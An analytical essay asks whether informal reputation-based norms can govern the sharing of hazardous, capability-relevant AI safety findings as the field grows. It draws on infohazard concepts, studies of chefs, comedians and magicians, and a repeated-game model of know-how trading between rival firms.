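# Can informal norms govern the sharing of hazardous AI research as the safety community grows?

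## Hazardous findings, informal norms and what it means to govern with them

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through failures of the systems themselves. Some of its findings would also help someone build a more capable or more dangerous system. Researchers who make such a finding can publish it, keep it to themselves, or tell a few people they trust, some of whom work for other organisations. Often no contract requires those people to keep the finding secret. They do so because their colleagues expect it and would think less of anyone who talked.

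Suppose a researcher at a small non-profit is studying how a language model picks up patterns from the text in its prompt. To test an idea, she changes one step of the training procedure and unexpectedly finds that the model reaches its usual performance with a fifth less computation. A friend on the safety team of a large AI company could tell her whether the effect holds in bigger models, and the friend's team could use the insight behind it. But the company and its rivals could also use the more efficient training method. She can tell nobody, ask the friend, send a draft to a dozen people or post the result online, and she can share it more widely later but can't undo any sharing she has already done.

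In a similar documented case, a December 2022 paper proposed H3, a language model design that largely replaces attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate each word to the others. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length *n*, while H3's grows as *n* log *n*, so H3 needs far less computation for long texts. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points out that the H3 team credited research by the AI company Anthropic into "induction heads", components that help a model continue patterns. This was interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside a neural network and which many people pursue for safety reasons. The post's author doubted that H3 would bring very capable AI much closer, yet concluded that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. One commenter answered that, as far as they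 knew, no such borrowing had produced a real advance that lasted as models grew. That answer looks weaker now, because *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with several fundamental improvements to models, although it counts much informal analysis as interpretability.

A larger example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. As the 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* recounts, it also made modern chatbots possible, and the profits from them led to more research on capabilities.

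### Hazard, finding and norm

The philosopher Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards*, defining it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. AI researchers usually apply the term to the information itself and shorten it to "infohazard". Conjecture, an AI company that published its internal infohazard policy, notes that people also use the short form for information that hurts whoever hears it. The company itself is concerned with information that speeds up the arrival of highly capable AI.

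Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can do harm, and three apply to the researcher whose training method uses less computation. Her code and settings are a data hazard. The idea that changing this one step saves computation is an idea hazard, and it may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Withholding the code therefore protects little if she mentions the idea in conversation. If the method already appears unnoticed in an old paper, pointing to it creates an attention hazard. A clumsy attempt to suppress it can do the same, because rivals may infer that it is valuable.

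A capability-relevant finding is a result, method or fact that would help someone build a more capable AI system, whatever the finder was looking for. Such findings include more than training tricks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists AI development among the dangerous capabilities, alongside cyber-offence and weapons acquisition, so a finding that makes models better at building other models is also capability-relevant. Whether a capability-relevant finding is also an information hazard depends on how much harm one expects from more capable AI arriving sooner or becoming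 available to more people. Safety researchers disagree about that, so they also disagree about which findings should be withheld.

An informal norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow and enforce themselves, without contract or law. Helmke and Levitsky (2003), in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, add that breaking the rule must bring some sanction from others. In an example they borrow, people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, and nobody minds if someone keeps a coat on, but they take off their hats in church because others expect it. Much of the silence in AI research also has practical causes and doesn't come from a norm. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that most unpublished safety work at AI companies probably stays unpublished because writing it up takes time and many results are small. A count of unpublished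 findings therefore cannot show that a norm of caution exists.

Norms are one of several restraints on what people do. In *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, the legal scholar Ellickson sorts these restraints by who applies them. Restraint can come from a person's own conscience, from an injured party who retaliates, or from outside the dispute. The outsiders are acquaintances who gossip about offenders or shun them, private organisations that fine or expel them, and the state. The researcher and her friend may be subject to several of these restraints at once.

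| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who acts on a breach | Example in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The state | Courts | Trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information if its holder takes steps to keep it secret |
| Contract | The parties who sign | The injured party, if necessary in court | A non-disclosure agreement between a company and an outside evaluator |
| Organisation's policy | The employer | Managers | Review of papers before publication |
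| Informal norm | Members of a group, through what they expect of each other | Any member | Not passing on what someone said in confidence |

Contracts and informal norms can overlap. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes non-disclosure agreements, which are ordinary contracts, so that companies can show sensitive material to outside evaluators. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) collects opinions from safety researchers, including one contributor's proposal for "legally non-binding, honor based NDAs". Such an agreement would look like a contract but have only the force of a norm. The same contributor observed that researchers at different organisations had little infrastructure for communicating securely with each other.

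### Credit, advantage and the safety of outsiders

A rule about sharing knowledge can protect the finder's credit, the finder's advantage over rivals, or people outside the group whom the knowledge might harm. Research on how groups control knowledge without law has mostly concerned credit and advantage. In *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, Fauchart and von Hippel coined the term in their title for a set of informal norms that gives a group's members rights over knowledge the law does not protect. They found such a system among French chefs. One of its norms is that someone who learns a secret from a colleague does not tell others without permission. This norm makes selective revealing possible, where a person tells a secret to chosen people and expects them to keep it.

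The researcher with the training method wants to do exactly this, but the exception for permission shows how far her case differs from that of recipes. A finder can sensibly waive a rule that protects their own property, but cannot consent to risks on behalf of strangers. A norm that protects the finder's advantage also leaves the finder free to exploit the discovery, whereas a norm for the safety of outsiders may have to bind the finder as well. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection, described the community he would create if he could. Its members would share interpretability research freely among themselves, keep it from the wider world, and commit not to use it to advance capabilities.

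Hazardous findings also change how norms are enforced. A finder whose method turns up in a rival's product can often recognise it, work out who talked and stop confiding in that person. But if a leaked training method helps somebody build a dangerous system two years later, the people it injures had no part in the original exchange, and may not know that a method leaked or that anyone had promised to keep it secret. In Ellickson's terms, this removes retaliation by the injured party and leaves conscience and third-party punishment, in which members who lost nothing themselves punish the violator.

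Legal scholars have debated whether close-knit groups produce good rules. *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* describes and then criticises a well-known hypothesis that efficient norms arise in close-knit groups whose members are well informed and similarly endowed, and whose cooperation does not harm outsiders. With hazardous findings, harm to outsiders is the whole problem. Two friends at different companies who trust each other and trade training methods are cooperating well, but they may be making everyone else less safe.

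A company that hides a method to stay ahead of competitors also keeps it from reckless developers, so an observer can't tell from the company's silence whether its motive is competition or safety. Using the method in its own next model, however, serves only the competitive motive. Researchers who want credit usually have a reason to share their findings, since they mostly earn credit by publishing.

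### Who shares, and why

The AI safety community is growing fast, but it has no membership list and no officer who could admit or expel anyone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety teams inside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities; university groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence; and independent researchers. The forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, connect them, as do training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. Funding also connects them. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that also supports Transformer, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many members live in London or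 the San Francisco Bay Area, where, according to the article, it is hard to imagine a safety researcher without close friends or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company.

These people talk across organisations because their work requires it. Companies hold the most advanced models, and many outside researchers feel they cannot study the state of the art without them. Formal publication is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers therefore also share work through messages, drafts and forum posts. Safety research gives them a further reason to share, because a technique that stays inside one company protects only that company's models. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee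 as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally" anyway. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the social ties that Transformer describes.

### Reasons for secrecy and what it costs

Researchers and companies withhold safety work for very different reasons. Some findings, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, would help competitors or attackers, and others would embarrass the company. Some researchers worry that text about misbehaving models will end up in the training data of later ones. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists dual-use concerns beside public relations and commercial motives, and an outsider usually cannot tell which of them decided a given case. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who mostly commented on how a paper would look.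 If the norm is to defer to anyone who cites a hazard, a company concerned about its image can use one as a respectable excuse for withholding work.

The most direct harm from secrecy is that teams spend money and computing time on problems that others have already solved. Secrecy also slows the development of tools that improve through use. One participant in the debate over Hobbhahn and Chan's post compared interpretability software to early cars, which improved through thousands of small changes by many people. On this view, secrecy does little harm if a single insight will solve the problem, but a great deal if the solution is a widely used set of tools. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that excessive secrecy can also obstruct international cooperation and independent safety research, and recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than restrictions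 on whole fields.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a claim, though it is unclear how much checking is lost in practice. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten published alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was a small pilot coded by one person, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to 27.8%. Still, the result suggests that published work often goes unchecked too, even though publication lets outsiders check it.

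Researchers weigh these costs very differently. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that he opposed secrecy, that newcomers worried far too much about side effects on capabilities, and that work too harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. Others replied to the post that the field already published too much. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers publish most work widely, but at first show work with high capabilities potential only to a small number of trusted people and organisations. They added that a few decisions will account for most of the impact, so five harmless publications are little evidence that the sixth will be harmless.

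Their proposal, selective revealing, depends on the trusted people behaving as expected and on many researchers setting roughly the same limits on what they share. An individual can always argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, advise researchers to set that argument aside and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", which makes the question one about a norm.

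### When a norm governs

A norm governs the sharing of hazardous findings if it meets four tests: people know the rule, others notice breaches, violators lose something they value, and the rule covers everyone able to do the harm. People can sincerely hold a norm even if it doesn't control what happens.

To know the rule, a researcher has to know which findings it covers, whom she may tell, and what the listener may then do. Agreeing to be careful is not enough. Advice can diverge widely even on the narrower question of what to do about somebody else's worrying paper. In the forum thread *If I encounter a capabilities paper that kinda spooks me*, one reply recommended consulting a trusted confidant and leaning strongly towards doing nothing, another recommended posting about it on LessWrong, and a third suggested emailing Anthropic. Shared expectations matter because people follow a norm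 when they prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*. A researcher who thinks everybody else is already talking therefore has little reason to stay silent.

Breaches are hard to notice when the secret is an idea. A rival laboratory that adopts the cheaper training method may have heard of it from the friend or found it independently. If the laboratory does not publish its training methods, outsiders do not even see that it adopted this one. A long period without known violations is therefore weak evidence of compliance, unless someone was in a position to see any that occurred.

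How much violators stand to lose depends on what the group controls. Fauchart and von Hippel note that norms bind people who need the group's rewards, and that very high-status members and low-status members who do not plan to stay often conform less. In AI safety, the rewards include early access to results, invitations to collaborate, jobs and grants. These matter a lot to a young researcher who hopes for a career in the field, and probably less to a senior engineer with offers from several AI companies.

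Norms about hazards need wider compliance than norms about credit or competitive advantage. The system can survive one member in fifty stealing a colleague's idea, since only that colleague suffers, but if one in fifty releases a dangerous method, everyone has it. Under the unilateralist's curse, the more people who can each release something alone, the likelier it is that one of them misjudges and does so. Many of the people who could release or rediscover a capability-relevant finding are also outside the safety community and have no obligations to it. An academic at the University of Melbourne, replying to Hobbhahn and Chan, wanted to recruit many university researchers into alignment work and expected them to prefer dual-use topics. He thought this would be progress, and remarked that success would "dilute the power" of the forum's norms over publishing.

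## Interviews and surveys in professions that guard knowledge by reputation

Chefs, stand-up comedians and magicians earn their living from knowledge that the law barely protects. A rival could copy most recipes or jokes with little risk of a lawsuit, yet chefs and comedians say they mostly leave each other's work alone. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed them to find out why. The results give detailed evidence on how people enforce a rule about knowledge through reputation, and on who can ignore it without serious consequences. They cannot show directly whether a norm can contain a hazard, because recipes and jokes don't endanger anyone.

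### French chefs

Fauchart and von Hippel published their study of French chefs in *Organization Science* in 2008. They chose haute cuisine because new recipes matter greatly to a leading chef's income and the law barely protects them. A recipe is rarely original enough for a patent, and copyright covers the text of a cookbook but not the ingredients and method. A chef could treat a hidden technique as a trade secret and have employees sign contracts to protect it, but the chefs thought this was rarely worth the cost. Some do write to a former employee's new restaurant to say that the person may not reveal trade secrets, but no interviewee could recall a chef going to court.

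The researchers approached twelve chefs working near Paris and interviewed ten, seven of whom held stars from the Michelin restaurant guide. Three norms came up in every interview. A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, although creative variations are fine. A chef who learns a secret from a colleague must not tell others without permission. A chef must also credit the author of a recipe. These norms were unwritten, and one interviewee, who trusted colleagues not to pass on what they learned from him, said, "I do not have to say this."

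Colleagues gossip about a chef who breaks these norms, think less of him and stop answering his questions. A wronged chef can also alert colleagues himself. When a former employee demonstrated a famous chef's recipes on television without naming him, the chef wrote to accuse the employee of "a rare ingratitude" and sent copies of the letter to colleagues.

People may describe norms in an interview that they don't enforce in practice. Fauchart and von Hippel therefore posted a questionnaire to 485 chefs recognised by the Michelin guide. They received 104 replies, 94 of them usable. In the past year, 90% of the chefs had received at least one request for recipe information from a colleague, and 28% had received six or more. Each chef described the latest request they had granted and the latest they had refused, and judged how each requester was likely to behave. If chefs enforce the norms,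 they should have expected better behaviour from those they told than from those they refused.

| What the chef expected of the requester | Answers analysed | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Will not copy the recipe exactly | 61 | below 0.0035 |
| Will credit the author | 72 | below 0.014 |
| Will ask permission before passing the information on | 65 | below 0.063 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if expectations had nothing to do with the chef's decision. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The results for copying and credit meet that standard, but the result for the rule against passing on information, which matters most for controlling hazards, does not. The tests were also one-sided, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, raising the one for passing on information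 to about 0.13 and leaving those for copying and credit below 0.05. Fauchart and von Hippel nevertheless describe the difference as significant for all three norms. With only 65 answers, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect, so the result doesn't show that chefs disregard the rule. But it means that most of the evidence for the rule comes from ten interviews.

One possible explanation is that chefs know less about who breaks this rule. They can see a copied dish on a menu and notice a missing credit on television, but secrets get passed on in private. The rule also covers less than the others, because it applies only to what a chef can hide. About a tenth of the chefs said colleagues could easily reproduce all their recipes without help, and another 40% thought only around a quarter of their recipes would be difficult to reproduce.

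Fauchart and von Hippel acknowledge that a chef who refuses to share with an untrustworthy colleague may only be protecting his own recipe, not punishing anyone. They argue that such refusals support the norm anyway, because people with bad reputations still get less information. This argument is fair for recipes, where acting in self-interest also enforces the norm, but not for hazardous findings, whose leaks mostly harm strangers.

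The chefs may also have justified their refusals afterwards by thinking worse of the people they had refused. To reduce this risk, the researchers scattered the relevant questions among others and did not tell the chefs that the study concerned norms. A more serious limit is that they questioned only the chefs who held the information and had no data on what the recipients did with it. The survey therefore measured whom chefs trust, and it cannot be used to estimate how many secrets were kept.

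Chefs don't keep their best recipes secret for long. They often serve a new dish exclusively for a while and then publish it in a cookbook or present it on television, sometimes leaving out an ingredient or a technique. High-value information, meaning information about a dish central to the menu and unique among competitors, made up 78% of the recipe information they would reveal in public but only 26% of what they would tell privately to anyone who asked. Most said they published to attract customers and build their reputation. The norms help a chef control when a recipe comes out and who gets the credit. An AI researcher could follow the same norms perfectly and still post her own hazardous training method online.

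### Engineers and scientists at rival organisations

Some chefs also expect that sharing a secret, or refusing to, will affect whether the other person shares with them. Of 68 chefs who described a request they had granted, 22 expected the other person to become more willing to share in return. When they described a refusal, 23 of 68 expected the other person to become less willing. Most of the rest expected no change, usually because the two already shared equally.

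Von Hippel had earlier described the same practice among engineers at steel minimills, plants that make steel mainly from scrap. The engineers gave technical help to colleagues at competing firms, which is worthwhile when the knowledge received outweighs the advantage given away. Kreiner and Schultz in 1993 and Bouty in 2000 studied informal exchange between researchers at different organisations. Fauchart and von Hippel note that the chefs' norms on passing on information and giving credit resemble norms that such studies reported among scientists. Scientists probably have no equivalent of the norm against exact copying, because they value attempts to replicate experiments. The rule against passing on information therefore seems to exist well beyond restaurant kitchens, including in settings much closer to AI research.

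Employed researchers are in a harder position than head chefs, though. A chef usually decides what happens to his own recipes, but an engineer who helps a friend at a rival firm may be giving away something the employer owns. The researcher with the cheaper training method has the same problem with the friend she tells, who owes her discretion but also owes the company useful work.

Trading secrets also favours people who have some to offer, so a newcomer with none gains little from it and has little to lose from exclusion. A rule that developed to support such trade gives nobody a reason to withhold a dangerous finding from a partner who can offer another in return.

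### Who owns a joke

The central norm among comedians forbids performing someone else's joke. For *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, Oliar and Sprigman (2008) interviewed nineteen working comedians by telephone. They picked half at random from a list on Comedy Central's website and found the others through a MySpace group or personal contacts. Copyright protects a joke's wording but not its idea, so a thief can avoid liability by rephrasing it. Most comedians also cannot afford to sue, and Oliar and Sprigman found no copyright lawsuits between rival comedians.

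In place of the law, comedians have a set of ownership rules that are simpler than copyright and often stricter:

- Whoever thinks of the premise owns the joke, even if a friend supplies the punchline.
- Someone who buys a joke owns it completely, on the strength of a spoken agreement. The writer can no longer perform it or even claim publicly to have written it.
- If two comedians have similar jokes, the first to perform theirs on television keeps it.
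- Ownership never expires.

The norms cover ideas as well as wording. One interviewee thought that anybody could joke about sex in a church, but that the idea of a priest walking in on the couple belonged to whoever had it first.

Oliar and Sprigman attribute the simplicity of comedians' norms to the lack of a court. Other comedians have to punish violators, and they can take sides only if they can easily tell who owns a joke. Shared ownership would make this harder, so the norms don't recognise it. A rule about hazardous findings would be hard to make as simple. Witnesses and recordings can often establish who told a joke first, but judging whether a finding is hazardous requires predicting the harm it could cause.

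### How comedians catch and punish thieves

Comedians detect joke theft together. A club may put eight or ten of them on the same bill, and they watch each other's acts out of curiosity and to look for stolen material. A comedian who recognises their own joke usually confronts the other in person, says how long they have performed it and names people who have heard it. Most disputes end there, and the accused may drop the joke or the two may agree not to tell it on the same night or in the same part of the country. A few interviewees had realised only when challenged that they had absorbed another person's joke.

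If talking to the thief fails, the injured comedian complains to others, and friends may refuse to share a bill with the thief. Booking agents, many of them former comedians, may stop taking the thief's calls. One interviewee learned that another comedian had performed ten minutes of his act, word for word, at a club in Akron. The interviewee told the audience what had happened and performed the same ten minutes, and the club never hired the other man again. Some clubs flash a light to warn the person on stage that a known thief has come in. Interviewees had also heard of violence, but none had seen it or taken part in it.

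This is better evidence of third-party punishment than the chefs' survey, because comedians gave up bookings or risked a quarrel over jokes stolen from others. Their motives were partly selfish, since an unpunished thief may steal from them next.

The norm against joke theft appears to work best where other comedians are watching. Oliar and Sprigman heard that theft was more common on cruise ships and at corporate events, where few other comedians see the show. This is hearsay, and nobody counted the thefts, but it offers a rare comparison of the same norm in the same profession under different chances of detection. Training runs inside an AI company are similarly hard for outside researchers to see.

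### How the norm arose

American comedians once copied each other freely. In vaudeville, the variety theatre of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, originality mattered little. The comedian George Burns recalled a theatre in North Dakota that posted a list of about a hundred jokes performers had already used there. Visiting comedians wrote the jokes down and told them at their next booking. As late as the 1940s, Milton Berle joked about stealing other comedians' material. Comedians of his generation told strings of interchangeable one-liners and competed mainly on timing and delivery.

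The norm against stealing jokes began to emerge in the early 1960s, when Lenny Bruce, Mort Sahl and others were replacing one-liners with personal and political monologues. Oliar and Sprigman explain the change with the economist Harold Demsetz's theory that people establish property rights once the benefits exceed the costs of enforcement. The benefits rose because a vaudeville thief could spoil a joke only in the towns he visited, while a thief on television could spoil it for the whole country. Enforcement became easier because a personal story is more recognisable than a stock joke about mothers-in-law. The comedy clubs that spread in the 1970s and 1980s brought comedians together, and online video later provided dated evidence.

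Oliar and Sprigman think that the norm and the new style of comedy encouraged each other, and that wider social changes such as the decline of censorship also played a part. They date the norm to before the club circuit and long before online video, so clubs and online video may have strengthened it but cannot have started it.

The comedians' norm is still relevant to a growing research community because it worked in a scattered group, whereas earlier scholars had mostly expected such norms in small, close-knit ones. The United States has perhaps 3,000 working comedians, and many of them will never meet. Oliar and Sprigman attribute the norm's success to the lack of effective law, comedians' ability to monitor each other, and a good flow of information about copying. If they are right, a norm can survive growth as long as breaches remain visible and news of them spreads. News spreads quickly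 in AI research, but breaches are much harder to see.

### Accusations on social media

The internet has made some accusations faster and more public. In 2006 a member of eGullet, a forum for chefs and food enthusiasts, noticed that photographs on the website of Robin Wickens's Melbourne restaurant closely matched dishes at famous American restaurants. Wickens had worked briefly at one of them. He took the photographs down and argued that cooks always imitate and develop what they see, but most of those who replied condemned him. Fauchart and von Hippel recount that the discussion lasted five days and that he wrote letters of apology to two of the American chefs. Members could judge the case so quickly because anyone could compare the pictures, but no such comparison would reveal that a chef had passed on a colleague's secret in conversation.

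Comedians have found it harder to establish the facts. Hopper (2024), in *Copyright Is a Joke*, surveyed 21 professional comedians in New York between December 2022 and February 2023. About a quarter said someone had stolen a joke from them, and 60% knew of at least one theft in their professional circle. The most common action taken was to criticise the accused privately among colleagues. A quarter of respondents said nothing had happened after an accusation. None of them thought private criticism was enough to enforce the norm consistently.

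This is a gloomier picture than the one from 2008, although 21 comedians in one city cannot establish a trend. Hopper's study also helps explain why bystanders hold back. Most respondents who had noticed identical sets found it difficult to tell whether the copying was deliberate, and comedians with no stake in a dispute rarely stepped in unless they were sure that it was and knew who had written the material first. One of them saw a comedian perform what looked like a friend's set, but didn't know whose it had been originally and said nothing, and both the performer and the friend kept getting work.

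Such doubts are reasonable because a resemblance can be a coincidence. After a freelance comedian sued the television host Conan O'Brien over several jokes, O'Brien pointed out in his own defense that Twitter had more than 321 million monthly users, many of them inventing jokes about the same news. The more people work on the same material, the more often two of them will reach the same result independently, and the weaker a resemblance becomes as evidence of theft. The same applies to AI research as more teams look for cheaper ways to train models. Growth could therefore weaken enforcement even if every member cared about the norm as much as before.

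A larger audience does not remove this uncertainty. After at least three comedians accused Amy Schumer on Twitter of stealing their jokes, members of the public made compilation videos comparing her material with other people's. Schumer denied it. The accusers later deleted their posts, and one withdrew the accusation on the radio, but the public argument never settled whether she had stolen the jokes. Hopper uses the case to argue that famous comedians can escape punishment, since Schumer's career continued to thrive. The case supports that argument only if she stole the jokes. If she did not, it shows that an accusation can persist after it is withdrawn, since viewers were still calling her a thief in comments years later.

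About half of Hopper's respondents wanted more legal protection, though few wanted to sue anyone. Additional measures outside the law were more popular, including a comedians' union and a system in which clubs record reports of theft and ban thieves. Hopper suggests that clubs could keep dated recordings of every show so that comedians can check who told a joke first. For AI findings, the equivalent would be a record of who learned what and when, which informal conversations rarely produce.

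### Who can ignore the group

Concern for reputation has little effect on people who don't need the group's approval, such as its most eminent members. Fauchart and von Hippel take this point from a 1976 review of research on groups in general. They did not test it on chefs, which would have been difficult because none of the 94 chefs whose answers they analysed had three Michelin stars. France had 26 three-star restaurants in 2005. Most of the chefs in the sample held one star, so they had a reputation worth protecting and more to gain by improving it.

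The interviews with comedians provide more direct evidence about status. Many of Oliar and Sprigman's interviewees said that enforcement was unlikely to succeed against a thief more popular than the victim. Refusing to share a bill with the thief works only if the club would rather lose the thief than the people who object, and a club owner may well keep whoever sells more tickets. Audiences offer little help; some interviewees estimated that only 10 to 20% of an audience cares about originality. AI companies have influence over their researchers much as clubs do over comedians. If a company rewards an engineer for a valuable method without asking where it came from, disapproval from researchers elsewhere may do the engineer little harm.

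Fame doesn't always make people immune to informal punishment, however. Robin Williams, long accused of using other comedians' lines, said he had done so only by accident and had paid for them. He also said he avoided comedy clubs because he was tired of the looks he got there. The accusations did not end his career, but he lost the company of other comedians, which he evidently valued. Oliar and Sprigman see a danger of excessive punishment in his case, since comedians have no neutral judge and no appeal. A group's power over someone seems to depend on whether that person still wants something the group can withhold. A senior AI researcher who no longer needs a job or a grant from the safety community may still want its invitations and respect.

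The evidence about newcomers is mixed. Comedians tend to forgive beginners who borrow material, partly because beginners are still finding a style and partly because they perform to small crowds and do little damage. The same leniency would be risky in hazardous research, where a single post by a newcomer can do as much harm as one by a famous scientist.

Outsiders can ignore the norms. Fauchart and von Hippel give the example of fashion, where mass-market retailers quickly copy the work of leading designers. The retailers presumably don't see themselves as members of the designers' community, so its disapproval means little to them. The copying may not hurt the designers, because it can push wealthy customers to buy new designs sooner. When a dangerous method reaches a developer outside the safety community, no comparable effect reduces the damage.

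Magicians' norms are closer to hazard control because they protect secrecy itself. Magicians expect each other not to explain tricks to the public. The legal scholar Jacob Loshin studied these norms in *Secrets Revealed*. Oliar and Sprigman contrast such secrets with jokes, whose content is plain to everyone who hears them. In the late 1990s the American network Fox broadcast programmes in which a masked magician explained how well-known tricks worked. Other magicians could shun him, but they couldn't make the viewers forget, and his audience and fee came from outside the profession.

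These studies offer the least evidence about people who leave the profession. Oliar and Sprigman plausibly suggest that social sanctions may not deter comedians close to retirement, but they describe no such case. The chef's letter to the former employee who had appeared on television shows that former colleagues sometimes break the norms and can still suffer for it if they stay in the trade. But all these researchers recruited working professionals who had done fairly well: chefs in the Michelin guide, comedians on a television channel's list, and performers at clubs that pay professionals. They did not seek out people who had quit, or whom colleagues had driven out, and ask what they did with the secrets they knew.

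## Models of when reputation can keep a secret

Interviews can show that chefs and comedians enforce rules about knowledge, but not how much turnover or growth those rules would survive. Mathematical models help with that question because they use exact values for a secret and for the loss from a breach. Most of them leave out friendship and conscience, so real people may keep secrets that the self-interested people in a model would reveal.

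### What a swap is worth

In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) built a model to explain why engineers at competing steel minimills helped each other. He interviewed managers at eleven American firms and found that ten traded know-how about their production processes, sometimes with direct competitors. When a rival's engineer called for help, the engineer who took the call judged how much the information mattered. He refused if it was vital to his own firm's position, but otherwise he usually helped if the caller seemed knowledgeable enough to return the favour. Nobody kept accounts, but people who received help felt a strong obligation to repay it.

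In the model, two rival firms each start with one secret of equal value, and each can reveal its secret or keep it. R is what a firm earns from a secret after sharing it with a trading partner, and ΔR is the extra it would earn by not sharing. The last column below uses illustrative values of R = 10 and ΔR = 6, which are not estimates for any industry.

| The firm | Its rival | The firm's earnings | Illustration |
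|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its secret | Reveals | 2R + ΔR | 26 |
| Reveals | Reveals | 2R | 20 |
| Keeps its secret | Keeps its secret | R + ΔR | 16 |
| Reveals | Keeps its secret | R | 10 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns ΔR more by keeping its secret. Yet if R exceeds ΔR, each firm earns more when both reveal (2R) than when both keep quiet (R + ΔR). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by not cooperating but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The full definition also requires that steady cooperation pay better than taking turns at exploiting each other. Two rounds of cooperation earn a firm 4R, while exploiting its rival in one round and being exploited in the other earns it 3R + ΔR, so this requirement is also met if R exceeds ΔR. If ΔR is larger than R, both firms do better by staying silent, and there is no exchange for reputation to protect.

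### How long the partners must expect to deal with each other

Two firms that will never meet again have no selfish reason to reveal anything. If they expect to keep dealing, the prospect of losing future trades can give each a reason to share its secrets in return. Suppose each firm has a new secret to offer in every round and permanently refuses to trade with a partner who once took a secret and gave nothing back. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one.

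A firm that cheats gains ΔR immediately. In every later round it earns R + ΔR instead of 2R, a loss of R − ΔR. Because δ + δ² + δ³ and so on add up to δ/(1 − δ), all those losses together are worth δ(R − ΔR)/(1 − δ) today. Honest exchange survives if this is at least as large as the gain:

δ(R − ΔR)/(1 − δ) ≥ ΔR

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling common terms gives δ ≥ ΔR/R. This threshold follows from von Hippel's payoffs, though he does not state it. In the illustration, δ must be at least 0.6.

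The weight on the next round, δ, depends on patience and on whether the partner will still be there. If a firm discounts the next round to 0.9 and there is a 30% chance that its partner leaves first, δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and trade survives. With a 40% chance of departure, δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and trade fails. The threshold is a one-in-three chance of departure. Higher turnover can therefore end trade even when people are as honest as before.

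This calculation assumes that the partner's successor knows nothing about past breaches. If colleagues remember them, or if the partner moves elsewhere in the community and talks about them there, turnover does less damage. A community whose members change jobs often but stay in touch may keep secrets better than one whose members leave the field.

### When breaches go unnoticed

A cheat who escapes notice loses nothing. If *q* is the probability that the victim detects a breach, the expected loss shrinks in proportion and the condition becomes

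*q*δ(R − ΔR)/(1 − δ) ≥ ΔR

Turnover does more damage when detection is poor, and vice versa. With the same illustrative numbers, the detection rate needed to prevent cheating rises quickly as partners leave more often.

| Chance that the partner leaves each round | δ | Value today of the lost trade | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 36.0 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 17.1 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 10.3 | 58% |
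| 30% | 0.63 | 6.8 | 88% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 4.7 | Impossible |

A stable community can maintain its norms even if it misses many breaches, because a small chance of losing a long relationship is enough to deter members. If members come and go, the community has to catch nearly every breach.

### Why findings at the frontier of AI are hard to trade

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchange most know-how freely, but stop when their firms are about to compete for an important government contract and resume after the award. The know-how doesn't change, but before the deadline a rival has no time to develop it independently, so ΔR rises, perhaps above R. Von Hippel offers this as an anecdote that fits the model, not as a test of it.

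Von Hippel expected firms to trade know-how that any competent firm could develop with some time and money, because having it exclusively gives little advantage. He expected them to keep lasting secrets about know-how that took unusual insight or a major research effort. By these criteria, many capability-relevant findings have a high ΔR. AI companies compete from one model release to the next, so their position is always similar to that of firms in the weeks before a contract award. A training method that rivals would need six months to rediscover could put its owner ahead for two releases. Some methods also emerge only from experiments that few laboratories can afford to repeat. These claims about AI are inferences from von Hippel's criteria, since nobody appears to have measured R and ΔR for AI findings.

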